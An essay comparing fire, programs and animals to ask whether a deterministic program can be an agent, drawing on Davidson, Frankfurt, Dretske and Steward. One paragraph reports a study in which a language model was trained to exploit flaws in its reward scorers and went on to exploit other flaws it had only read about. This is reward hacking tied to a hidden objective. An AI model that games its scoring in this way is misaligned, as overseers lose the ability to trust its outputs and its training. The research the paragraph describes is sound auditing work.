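# Can a deterministic program be an agent? Fire, software and animals compared

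## The three cases and the terms needed to compare them

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely to be affected by events or pass on their effects. Adult humans have it and stones do not, but people disagree about most other things, partly because they mean different things by the word. Philosophers usually tie agency to intentions and reasons, some biologists extend it to every living thing, and software companies sell "AI agents". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), there is no agreed definition.

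A fire spreads through a forest, a computer program runs, and a cat stalks a mouse. All three change their surroundings through ordinary physical processes, but most people would call only the cat an agent. It is hard to say why, and harder to say whether some programs are agents too. The doubt is greatest about deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and starting state.

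### A fire

A fire needs fuel, an oxidising agent (usually the oxygen in air), heat, and an uninhibited chemical reaction, according to *Fire Dynamics*, a page from the American standards institute NIST. The flame on a piece of wood is burning vapour, which heat releases by breaking down the solid. The vapour mixes with air and burns in a thin zone, and some of the heat goes back into the wood and drives out more vapour. The flame also heats the fuel next to it. In the thermal theory behind *The Application of Flame Spread Theory to Predict Material Performance*, the advancing front is the place where the surface has reached its ignition temperature.

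In *Model experiments and theory of flame front propagation in forest fire*, Yarin, Zhang and Zussman (2026) used a row of ethanol-soaked cotton swabs to represent trees and lit one end. On the flat, with no wind, the flame crossed gaps of 9, 11 and 13 millimetres but not 15. Uphill, it still failed to cross 15 millimetres at slopes of up to about 22 degrees, but it succeeded on steeper ones. Downhill, it could not cross even 13 millimetres once the slope passed 13.5 degrees. Spacing, slope and fuel determined whether the flame crossed. Nothing in the flame detected that a gap was too wide or compensated for it.

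Larger fires can look more purposeful. NIST describes how a fire in a closed room dies down when the oxygen runs low and may flare up again when firefighters open the door. An onlooker could easily say that the fire had been waiting for air. But no part of a fire stores a target, such as a size or a direction, to compare with the fire's present state. A flame does help maintain the conditions for its own burning, so it is a self-maintaining process of a sort. Even so, the philosophers Villalobos and Ward (2015) point out in *Living Systems* that we do not say a candle flame consumes the wax because it seeks to keep existing.

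### Programs, from a script to a language model with tools

A program is a rule that takes a state *s* (what the memory holds) and an input *i*, and gives a new state *s*′ and an output *o*. The program is deterministic if the same *s* and *i* always give the same *s*′ and *o*, so the rule can be written as a function *f*(*s*, *i*) = (*s*′, *o*).

A short script might rename every photograph in a folder by its date. Someone who reads its ten lines knows what it will do.

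A chess program stores a position, generates the legal moves, then the replies to them, then the replies to those, down to some depth. It gives each resulting position a score. Working backwards, on the assumption that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it, the program returns the move with the best guaranteed score. Here something does play the part of a target, namely the score, and nobody wrote the moves down in advance. If the search runs to a fixed depth on one processor, the same position yields the same move every time. (A time limit, or several processors working at once, can upset this.)

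A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Another step picks one fragment and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The picking step usually uses pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula generates from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, the model should produce the same text, though small rounding differences in the hardware sometimes change the result.

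Developers build what the industry calls an AI agent by putting such a model in a loop with tools. A surrounding program scans the model's output for requests, such as to search the web or run a command, and carries them out. It then adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The goal is usually a sentence that a user typed. While the loop runs, the text grows but the network normally stays frozen, so the policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, no longer changes through learning. "Agent" here is a product label and doesn't settle whether the system has agency.

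### An animal acting on instinct

The cat has a body that needs food, senses that detect the mouse, and a nervous system that connects those senses to its muscles. Stalking is largely instinct, behaviour that an animal performs without having learned it, often in response to a specific stimulus. Kittens crouch, creep and pounce at small moving things before they have ever caught anything, although practice makes them much better hunters.

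An essay on animal agency in The Philosophers' Magazine presents instinct as setting a range of goals, often leaving the where, when and how to the animal, rather than as necessarily fixing a sequence of movements. Its example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. In an Australian rainforest, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one fail to tempt another spider out of the centre of its web. *Portia* went out of sight for about an hour, reappeared on a rock high above the web, let herself down on a thread and swung in to eat her prey. This single observation shows an unlearned aim and a route that fits the particular place, though it cannot show what went on inside the spider. The contrast with a chess program is therefore less sharp than one might expect, since the program also has a fixed aim and its moves depend on the position.

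### Determinism, chaos, randomness and predictability

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Calling a program deterministic is a much narrower claim, because it concerns only the function *f*. A deterministic program could run correctly in a world where determinism is false, provided the hardware keeps physical noise from affecting the result. If determinism is true, it applies to the cat and the fire as much as to the program.

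Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences at the start grow so fast that long-range prediction fails. Randomness, in the strict sense, means that the prior state does not fix the outcome, so pseudo-random numbers only look random.

Predictability, unlike determinism, depends on who is predicting and with what data and computing power. The French mathematician Laplace conflated the two when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position and so could compute the whole future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism*, the two are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite observers like us. The coin in the table below is a stock example that a Lander University philosophy page also uses.

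| Example | Does the earlier state fix the outcome? | Can people forecast it? |
|---|---|---|
| A program adds two numbers | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss, as classical physics describes it | Yes | Only with measurements nobody normally has |
| A chaotic weather model runs on a computer | Yes | For a while, if the starting data are slightly off |
| A pseudo-random generator produces a number | Yes | Yes with the seed, no without it |
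| One radioactive atom decays | No, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics | Only as odds |
| A gram of the same substance decays | Not atom by atom | Yes, very closely |

The last two rows show that randomness in the parts can go with a very predictable whole. Something similar happens in simulations. In *Are Forest Fires Predictable?*, Malarz, Kaczanowska and Kułakowski discuss cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule. They call deterministic automata the least predictable, whereas one can often calculate the average behaviour of probabilistic ones. In their own model, trees grow on a grid each spring and fires destroy connected clusters of trees each summer. Averaging the model gives a deterministic rule for calculating each year's tree density from the previous year's, and for many settings that rule is chaotic. They conclude that nobody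 can forecast burned area over the longer term. This is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about forests, because the comparison with Canadian fire records from 1970 to 2000 is only qualitative.

Real fires are also hard to forecast because, as Yarin and colleagues explain, the detailed physical models need data on fuel, moisture and turbulent air that forecasters often do not have.

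### Causing, acting, acting for a reason, and being to blame

In a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, agents in this sense are virtually everywhere, so the notion does not distinguish much. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine uses rust as an example, since one can say equally well that oxygen and water act on the iron or that the iron acts on them. A fire and a log look less symmetrical. But the dispute is about a narrower sense of acting. According to the Encyclopedia's entry *Action*, a cat that stalks a bird acts in a sense in which a fire does not, even if the fire is active and the log passive.

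Suppose a house burns down. A spark from faulty wiring could have caused the fire without anyone acting. If a cat jumped at a moth and knocked over a candle, the cat acted, but it had no reason to burn the house and presumably no idea that it might. A three-year-old who holds a match to the curtain acts for a reason, because she wants to see flames and believes the match will produce them. Few people would blame her. An adult who burns the house down for the insurance money is blameworthy, because he can understand why he should not.

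These four do not form a single scale. A landlord who knew about the wiring and left it alone may well deserve blame for the fire that the spark started, even though he did nothing (philosophers still disagree about whether such an omission is itself an action). There is also a level between the cat's jump and the child's match. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places purposeful or goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. Showing that a program acts therefore does not show that it acts for reasons, let alone that anyone should blame it. A program may also act even if nobody should blame it.

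### Why the quick answers fail

Programs only follow rules, which is perhaps the most common reason for not counting them as agents, but the same may be true of animals. Descartes thought animals were natural automata, more splendid than the clockwork of his day but of the same general kind. In the modern version, as Quanta Magazine describes it, organisms run routines that natural selection has refined over many generations. Critics of that view answer that no gene determines whether a hare fleeing from a fox darts left or right; the hare combines what it senses with what it has learned. This is a fair point against crude genetic determinism, but the hare could still be following a rule, because a rule can take sensation and memory as inputs. A chess program's move likewise depends on a position that its programmer may never have seen.

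Unpredictability is no better as a test of agency. Fires are unpredictable, but nobody takes that as evidence that they are agents. A chess program that beats its own programmer is also unpredictable to her, since she would not have lost if she could have predicted its moves. A hungry cat beside a mousehole is an agent, yet its behaviour is easy to predict.

Having a goal looks like a more promising criterion, and it excludes the fire, but it also seems to include the thermostat, which most people hesitate to call an agent. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when the reading is below a setting and off when it is high enough. If someone opens a window in January, the boiler burns more gas until the room is back at 20 degrees. The thermostat stores a target and, unlike the flame among the cotton swabs, compensates for a disturbance.

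One can accept the thermostat as a very minimal agent. One can also say that its goal belongs to whoever turned the dial, but then the chess program's goal belongs to its programmer, and one must explain why the aims that natural selection gave the cat are the cat's own. Or one can require more flexibility. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps closing the same switch, whereas a cat that finds one path blocked tries another. A chess program also tries alternatives within chess, and a language model with tools may issue a different command when the first one fails. Flexibility comes in degrees, and requiring it would count some programs as agents and exclude others.

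Five accounts define agency more carefully. On the causal account, established mainly by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if beliefs and desires, or in some versions inner guidance, cause it in the right way. Helen Steward, a British philosopher, holds that an agent has a two-way power to make a movement or not make it at the moment of acting, and that animals such as cats have this power. For Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Accounts from theoretical biology base agency on self-maintenance, so that something is an agent if it regulates its own activity to maintain the conditions it needs to continue. On an account from AI research, the test is whether a system would behave differently if its behaviour had different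 consequences.

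## Agency as movement caused by beliefs, desires or inner guidance

A woman who flips the switch in a dark room would explain her action by citing a desire (for light) and a belief (that the switch would provide it). In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that this desire and belief also caused her hand to move. People can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. For example, a man who would like more exercise may cycle to work only because his car has broken down, in which case his wish for exercise did not cause him to cycle.

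Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson’s early causal theory*, puts the theory into a formula. An agent A does φ intentionally if and only if, for some feature F:

1. A has a favourable attitude towards actions that have F;
2. A believes that doing φ has F;
3. this attitude and this belief cause A, in the right way, to do φ.

For the woman at the switch, φ is flipping it and F is "gets me some light".

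The theory also covers things people do unintentionally. Suppose that by turning on the light the woman alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson treats this as one event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. When the cat knocked over a candle while jumping at a moth, that would also be an action, because it was intentional under the description "jumping at a moth", provided that cats have beliefs and desires at all.

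This account is compatible with determinism. If the state of the world a century ago fixed everything since, then it fixed the woman's wish, her belief and the movement of her hand. The wish and the belief still caused the movement, which is all the theory requires, even though they had causes of their own. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), even Steward, who rejects the theory, calls it "tailor-made" for consistency with determinism. According to Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, most naturalists in the field accept both a causal theory of action and the view that free will is compatible with determinism.

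On this account, a chess program would fail to be an agent only if it had no beliefs or desires, or if they didn't produce its moves in the right way. Always playing the same move in the same position would not disqualify it.

### The climber who lets go

The words "in the right way" are there because of an example that Davidson himself devised. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. Davidson writes that "he never chose to loosen his hold" (quoted in *On deviant causal chains*, 2009).

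The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the desire and belief together cause the loosening. Without the words "in the right way", the theory would count this as an intentional action. But it seems not to be an action at all, since no other description of what his hands did makes it intentional either.

The climber's case differs from that of a nephew who sets out by car to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew didn't kill his uncle intentionally, but he was driving intentionally. The causal chain went astray after he had acted, whereas the climber's went astray between his mental states and his movement, so the climber didn't act at all.

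In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil reviews several attempts by philosophers to say what the right way is. One could require an intention as well as a belief and a desire, but forming the intention to let go now might be what unnerves the climber. One could require events to go according to the agent's plan, but almost everything people do departs a little from their plans, which leave out most of the detail anyway. Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the matter to neurophysiology. Keil replies that there is no natural distinction between normal and deviant causes, just as there is none between the effects and side effects of a medicine, which differ only in whether people want them.

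Other proposals treat deviant cases as breakdowns. David Armstrong compared them with a computer whose internal processes have become disorganised, but the climber's reasoning seems to work properly until it has produced its result. Alfred Mele focuses on a later stage, the system that controls the muscles. He imagines beings in whom any interference with the normal guidance of a movement shuts that system down. Such beings could never let go as the climber did, but Mele leaves open whether humans are built like that.

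Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and Keil defends him. They hold that excluding every deviant case would require exceptionless laws connecting attitudes with actions, and that no such laws exist. This leaves the theory incomplete, but perhaps still tenable, since people can usually recognise a deviant case without a general rule.

The same difficulty arises for programs. Suppose a chess program's search settles on taking a rook, but the long search overheats the processor, and the resulting fault makes the machine print exactly that move. The search caused the output, and the output matches the move it favoured, but the program didn't play the move in the way it plays its other moves. As in the earlier case, the right inner state led to the right result without controlling it.

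### Frankfurt's spider

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it. He criticized causal theorists for looking to earlier events to distinguish actions from mere happenings, and argued that they should look at the movement while it is going on.

Frankfurt, quoted by Di Nucci, calls behaviour purposive if a mechanism is in place to compensate for forces that would push it off course, and if whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the correction. The mechanism need not intervene. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be happy with its speed and direction and never intervene, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Purposive behaviour is an action when the mechanism's activity counts as guidance by the agent.

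This explains the climber's case. He could not correct or stop the movement of his hands, so he was not guiding it.

It also covers creatures without much of a mind. Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in similar patterns because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The spider moves its legs only in the first case. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate, so intentions cannot explain the difference between a spider acting and merely moving. The difference is the same in humans, so intentions cannot explain it there either.

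A causal theorist can reply that human action is richer than a spider's walking, so the contrasts are not the same. Or she can say that spiders do have simple states that function like beliefs and desires, which the hour-long detour of *Portia* makes more plausible than it sounds. The spider argument seems to separate what it takes to act from what it takes to act for a reason, two questions that Davidson's formula treats as one.

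A defender of Davidson's account can also adopt Frankfurt's insight. Speaks suggests requiring that the belief and the desire continue to cause the movement for as long as it lasts. Frankfurt's coasting driver is a counterexample, because for the moment he is causing nothing. But the driver's readiness to intervene is a causal fact about him, since it concerns what he would do if the car began to swerve. The two accounts are therefore closer than Frankfurt suggests. Determinism is as harmless to his account as to Davidson's, because a deterministic system can be one that would steer left if it drifted right.

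The harder problem for Frankfurt is to say who or what does the guiding. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person widens her pupils, but she doesn't guide them herself. Frankfurt accepts this distinction between guidance by an agent and guidance by a mechanism inside it, but he relies on the notion of an agent to draw it. This matters little for people and spiders, because everyone can point to the agent. A thermostat is harder to classify. It compensates for an open window, so the heating is purposive by Frankfurt's definition, but we would already need to know whether the thermostat is an agent to say whether it guides the heating or is only a mechanism. The same problem arises for a language model with tools that tries a new command when the last one fails.

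Later philosophers have used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds problems with existing guidance theories and instead recommends Frankfurt's other idea, that actions and mere movements differ in themselves.

### Dretske on when meaning makes a difference

Even if a belief causes a movement, it may not matter what the belief is about. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains how the American philosopher Fred Dretske approached this problem. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is one there. A neuroscientist could trace the electrical impulses that made his muscles contract without ever mentioning a drink. The impulses then seem to produce the movement, with the meaning of the belief playing no part.

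Dretske's answer depends on separating triggering causes from structuring causes. If a garage door opens whenever the day gets warm, the triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is whatever led to the thermostat being wired to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the owner wants to let the dog out in warm weather. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

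Dretske argues that meaning can be a structuring cause. Suppose a rat is in a cage with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. F is the light being on, C is the state of the rat's brain that goes with it, and M is the pressing movement. At first C does not cause M. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. As this is repeated, C comes to cause M because C indicates F, meaning that C reliably occurs when the light is on. A brain state with no connection to the light would not have come to cause M. From then on C has the function of indicating F, and Dretske calls it a belief, or at least a primitive one. The light still triggers each press, but what C means explains why C produces pressing rather than something else.

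Many night-flying moths can hear the ultrasonic cries of bats, and they turn away or dive when they hear one. Here too, an inner state indicates something and causes a movement. But Dretske denied that the state's meaning explains the dive. The moth inherits the connection between the sound and the dive, so it would dive even if the sound had never had anything to do with bats during its life.

The obvious objection is that natural selection favoured the connection because the sound indicated bats. Dretske replied that selection explains why so many moths have this wiring today, but not why this particular moth has it, which is explained by its parents' genes. The distinction is real, but it is less clear that it settles whether the sound's meaning explains the moth's behaviour. Learning and selection both keep a connection because it worked, and one could reasonably hold that a meaning which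 shaped a lineage explains what its members do.

If Dretske is right, a machine's history matters more than its flexibility. An engineer wires a thermostat because the metal strip indicates temperature, so the strip's meaning helps explain the wiring, but only through the engineer's beliefs and goals. The same is true of a hand-written chess program, because its programmer decided which patterns in memory would stand for a knight and what the program would do with them.

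A trained network is more like the rat, because nobody chooses what its inner states will respond to. Training strengthens connections that improve the output, so a state that happens to carry useful information can come to control the output because it carries that information. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin applies Dretske's theory to machine learning and finds that networks trained on correct examples and networks trained by reward both meet its conditions. He thinks this is too generous and limits agency to systems trained by reward, since these learn to use how one output affects what they encounter next.

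On this view, it doesn't matter that the finished network no longer changes, just as the rat keeps its reason for pressing the lever after it stops learning. The view is harder to apply when a company trains one network and runs thousands of copies. Each copy receives its connections ready-made, much as the moth did, but from a network that learned them. The copies might share a single history of learning, or each might have only inherited the result, and Dretske's rat example doesn't help decide which.

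Lockery and Stich think that Dretske's account fits what was known about the neurobiology of conditioning quite well, but that it is a poor model of human belief. This seems fair, because a person can believe something she heard once and has never acted on, even though no reward has connected that belief to any movement.

### Steward's objections and the replies

Steward thinks the causal theory goes wrong much earlier, and she takes the long failure to explain "the right way" for beliefs and desires to cause a movement as a sign of this. Perhaps all anyone can say is that the right way is whichever way makes the agent the source of the movement. If so, the theory has not explained agency in terms of mental causes.

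She also points out that much of what people do has no obvious belief and desire behind it. People wander up and down a room for no particular reason, or jiggle a foot, and we can find a matching desire only by crediting them with wanting things they don't want in any ordinary sense. It is often clearer that animals are acting than that they have beliefs. Rosalind Hursthouse, whose examples Speaks discusses, found a similar problem with actions done from strong emotion. A man who kicks a broken refrigerator may want it to work, but he doesn't believe that kicking will mend it.

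Causal theorists answer that the beliefs and desires need not be conscious. In Davidson's example, a cook who adds spice to a stew without thinking about it acts intentionally if he would have reasoned from his beliefs and desires to adding the spice, had he been aware of them. Habits can also serve a larger goal, as changing gear serves the wish to get home. This answer works well for cooking and driving but is less convincing for the jiggling foot, which serves no goal, and for the man who kicks the refrigerator in anger. One can say that he wants to express his anger and believes that kicking will do so, but Speaks notes that there is often no justification for ascribing that belief and desire to him.

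The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest reply, which is that the theory may account only for intentional agency, and that simpler kinds of agency need no beliefs or desires. Steward's examples would then not refute the theory. But a moth or a program that failed Davidson's test could still be an agent of some simpler kind, so we could no longer use the theory to determine where agency begins.

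Causal theorists say that beliefs and desires cause bodily movements. Steward's most original objection is that they treat "bodily movement" as a neutral physical term. "No clock or computer or mobile phone 'has' a body", she writes. People speak of a body only where they already see an agent that owns and directs it. She says much the same about beliefs and desires, which always belong to somebody. If she is right, causal theorists only seem to explain agents in terms of something else, because their terms already presuppose an agent.

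A causal theorist could try replacing "body" with any movement or output of the physical system that contains the belief and the desire. Mele's answer to the problem of the missing owner is that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, and that the theory describes what happens when she acts and isn't meant to replace her. This is a good answer for humans and cats, because it is clear where a cat begins and ends, but it is less satisfying for software. The system that contains the relevant states might be the file of network weights, one running copy, or the whole loop with its tools and growing text, and the causal theory gives no reason for picking one of them.

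### Whether programs have beliefs and goals

Whether a program can meet Davidson's conditions depends on what counts as a belief. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes cats. Most causal theorists are less strict, but they still require real inner states with the right content, which Dennett's intentional stance does not.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. List concludes that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as having both. On these definitions, a chess program has beliefs and desires that cause its moves. But the definitions are so undemanding that a thermostat has beliefs and desires too, so anyone who denies that a thermostat is an agent needs a more demanding account of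 agency.

Nobody writes a language model's representations by hand, so researchers have to look for them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of places and events. They found that simple linear formulas applied to the models' internal activity could recover roughly where the places were and when the events happened. This was an early sign that such models hold organised information about the world. But information can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, and on the causal theory a belief has to affect behaviour.

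Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this by changing a model's inner states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they broke down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into components they could label. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these with components for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had an intermediate state that stood for Texas, and what that state stood for affected the output.

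The same researchers found something more like a goal. They gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Components for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote the first word of that line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A representation of the line's ending was therefore shaping the words that led up to it. This is strong evidence for the cases examined, because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. But their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The target also lasted for only one line of verse, which makes it very different from a cat's hunger.

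Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a longer-lasting example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents about invented flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. This looks a good deal like Davidson's formula with F as "gets a high score", because the model has information about which answers have F and a general tendency to produce answers that do. The result shows that a language model can have such a tendency after deliberate training, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have one.

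### The fire, the cat and the programs

The fire fails on every version of this account, since it has neither a target nor any means of correcting its course.

The cat guides its own movements, so Frankfurt's account includes it easily. Davidson's account includes it only without his requirement of language, which most people who have lived with a cat will suspect is too strict. On Dretske's account, a kitten's first pounce would be like the moth's dive, whereas an experienced hunter that has learned which rustle means a mouse pounces because of what the rustle means to it. It seems wrong that a kitten becomes an agent only after some practice. This counts against requiring learning for all agency, though acting on a belief may still require it.

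Some programs fit this account of agency better than others. The script that renames photographs has no goal of its own, and its author's beliefs and desires explain what it does. The chess program has states that work like a belief about the board and a preference among positions, which is enough under List's definitions but not Dretske's. A trained language model has a stronger case, because training gave its inner states their roles, and experiments show that some of them control its output through what they represent. It is less clear what desires, if any, it has. When a user types a goal, the model may represent it and work towards it, as an employee does with an instruction. But the employee also has her own reasons for doing what she is told, and experiments so far provide little evidence about whether a language model has anything similar.

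## Agency as a power that determinism would rule out

Davidson and Frankfurt could both accept that the state of the world a million years ago fixed every step a cat takes today, but Steward thinks that the cat would then not be acting, and the steps would only be happening to it. She calls this view Agency Incompatibilism. Philosophers who think that determinism rules something out usually mean free will or moral responsibility, which they usually credit only to humans. Steward thinks determinism would also rule out simpler actions, such as a cat crossing a room.

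### Settling what one's body does

Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, compares animals with a piece of potassium. When dropped into water, the potassium skids over the surface and catches fire. Its path depends on things like its size and shape, its speed on landing, the temperature of the water and the shape of the bowl. Most people would expect these facts, together with the laws of chemistry, to fix the path exactly, leaving nothing up to the potassium. Steward often gives her cat one bowl of wet food and one of dry. She thinks it is up to the cat which it eats first, and that the question stays open until the cat eats.

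In her terms, the cat settles the question. Other questions that an animal settles are where its body will be in a second's time and how fast it will be moving. It need not think about them to settle them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To act is to settle, at the time of acting, what one's body does.
2. Nobody can settle a question that something else has already settled.
3. An agent therefore needs a two-way power: when it makes a movement, it must also be able not to make it.
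4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled every movement long before it happened.
5. So if determinism is true, there are no agents.

Steward then argues that because cats and people plainly do act, determinism is false. *AJP Book Note*, Eagle's review of her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), quotes the version she gives there: if there are self-moving animals, the future is open; there are such animals; so universal determinism is not true.

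Much depends on what "settle" means. In an ordinary sense, a judge settles a dispute even if the evidence and her character made her ruling inevitable. Steward needs a stricter sense, in which the ruling must have been open until she gave it. Fewer people would agree that acting always involves settling in that sense. (List also rejects the fourth step as it applies to agents, because he thinks they can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic.)

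According to Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, Steward means that a deterministic world could not contain anything organised enough to behave as goats do. Beebee warns against taking her to mean only that goats in such a world could behave exactly like ours without being agents. Steward's actual view is bolder, and a deterministic machine that behaved as flexibly as a goat would count against it.

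### What instinct leaves open

Animals seem to have little choice about many of the things they do. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to refrain from stalking it. Steward accepts this, but says that the cat can still settle how it stalks the mouse, including which route it takes, how fast it goes, how often it stops to look, and where it crouches.

Her rule is that doing φ is an action only if it can also be described as doing V, where the agent was able not to do V. For the cat, φ might be stalking the mouse and V might be putting its left forepaw on that leaf at that moment. The stalking can be an action even if it was inevitable, but only if the cat's precise movements were not.

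Steward applies the same rule to people. A mother whose children are in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but she still settles whether to go in by the front door or the back, and whether to search upstairs first. Animals also sunbathe, groom or play when they have no pressing needs. Steward thinks it very unlikely that the past fixed exactly how long a cat lies in the sun.

So a two-way power does not require an animal to rise above its desires, but the alternatives that remain can look too trivial to matter. John Fischer, an American philosopher, raises this objection to similar alternatives in debates on blame, since nobody would blame an addict less for having been able to inject the other arm. Steward replies that she needs alternatives because there would be no agent without any, and that she does not rely on them to make blame fair.

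### The agency scheme and the evidence for it

Steward's case for the strict sense of settling is that it is part of how human beings think about agents from infancy. She describes a set of assumptions that she calls the agency scheme. When people see something as an agent, they assume that:

1. it is a source of its own motion;
2. it has a point of view, however rudimentary;
3. it perceives, wants and tries to get things, and may also believe and intend;
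4. it has a body, which it controls;
5. "he" or "she" may be a suitable word for it.

None of these refers to an open future. Steward adds that, within the scheme, no amount of wanting or resolving is enough to make a body move, because the agent must also act. She points to weakness of will, since people easily understand how someone can have excellent reasons to get up at six, firmly intend to, and still stay in bed.

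Citing developmental psychologists, she claims that infants show traces of the scheme at three months. She also argues that people can have a concept before they have a word for it. For example, many young children deny that humans are animals, yet they expect both to breathe, eat and feel pain. Such findings support the view that children distinguish agents from other things early, but they don't show that infants regard an agent's movements as undetermined.

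The American philosopher Shaun Nichols asked young children whether a ball that had rolled into a box could have done something else, and whether a person who had put a hand in the box could have. The children tended to say that the person could have done something else but the ball could not. In *The folk psychology of free will*, Nichols argues that young children already have a notion of agent causation, according to which agents cause their actions and could have done otherwise.

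A child who gives this answer about the hand may only mean that the person would have done something else if she had wanted to, which is compatible with determinism. Steward has a different reservation, which is that if agents cause their actions, we can ask how, and the answer "by acting" starts a regress. She prefers to say that an action is an agent's causing something else, such as the rising of an arm, so Nichols's results don't fit her view neatly. *Are the folk agent-causationists?* goes further and argues that his data do not support agent causation at all. In *Folk intuitions on free will*, Nichols later found that people treat agency as undetermined in some contexts and determined in others, which makes it harder to claim that everyone shares a single scheme.

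Even if everyone shared the scheme, it could be wrong. Steward answers that it probably evolved because it was useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals really do work differently from inanimate things. That seems reasonable, but the scheme's usefulness is weak evidence for the part of it that conflicts with determinism, because knowing that a leopard wants to eat you is useful whether or not the past fixed its movements.

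### How a whole animal could move its parts

A cat's leg moves because muscles contract, and they contract because neurons fire, triggered by other neurons. This seems to leave nothing for the cat itself to do. If the cat started the chain from outside its nervous system, it would need something like a soul, which Steward rejects. If an earlier event in its brain started the chain, one could ask what caused that event. Steward concludes that the whole animal contributes by controlling its parts during the movement, rather than by starting the chain. Philosophers call this control top-down or downward causation.

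The neuropsychologist Roger Sperry illustrated this kind of causation with a wheel rolling downhill. The wheel carries its atoms along, and they move as they do because the wheel is round. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected to all such examples that the parts and their arrangement already cause everything the whole is said to cause. The atoms and the bonds between them make up the round shape, so the wheel adds no further cause.

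Steward's reply depends on the idea of coincidence, which she illustrates with a story from Aristotle. A man goes to a well for a drink and meets ruffians, who kill him. Even if we traced the causes that brought the man to the well and those that brought the ruffians, their arriving together might still be a coincidence, with nothing further to explain it.

When Steward types a paragraph, eight fingers have to be over the right keys at the right times while she stays upright, watches the screen and remembers her English. This cannot be a coincidence, but if we trace each event in her brain to earlier events there, we explain one enormous coincidence by another. She concludes that some higher-level system must coordinate the parts, and that in an animal the highest such system is the animal itself. The same idea could explain how someone keeps a belief for years even if different neurons sustain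 it at different times.

The argument gives a good reason to think that describing each neuron in turn would leave something out, but it is less clear why the argument requires indeterminism. Beebee observes that Steward also finds top-down causation in whirlpools, and a whirlpool far from any animal could surely be deterministic. Steward also says that a car can demolish a wall even if facts about its weight and speed were enough to bring the wall down. Beebee argues that, in that case, a cat could move its leg even if facts about its neurons were enough to make the leg move.

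### Anscombe, Mayr and Mitchell

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested something close to Steward's view in her lecture "Causality and Determination" (1971). She held that a cause can produce an effect without making it inevitable. She also thought that human freedom requires physical indeterminism, and that the intentional behaviour of other animals might require it too.

In a later paper, Anscombe argued that if the particles that make up everything obeyed strictly deterministic laws, they would do all the causing. Saying that a cat crouched because it saw a bird would then be only a convenient way of speaking. Mayr (2022) reconstructs and rejects this argument in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*. Steward argues instead from what it is to settle something, and she extends her claim to all action, whereas Anscombe limits hers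 to intentional conduct.

Mayr answers that earlier states of the particles could fix later ones through the cat's seeing the bird. Determinism implies that the past fixes what happens, but not that only particles play a part in between.

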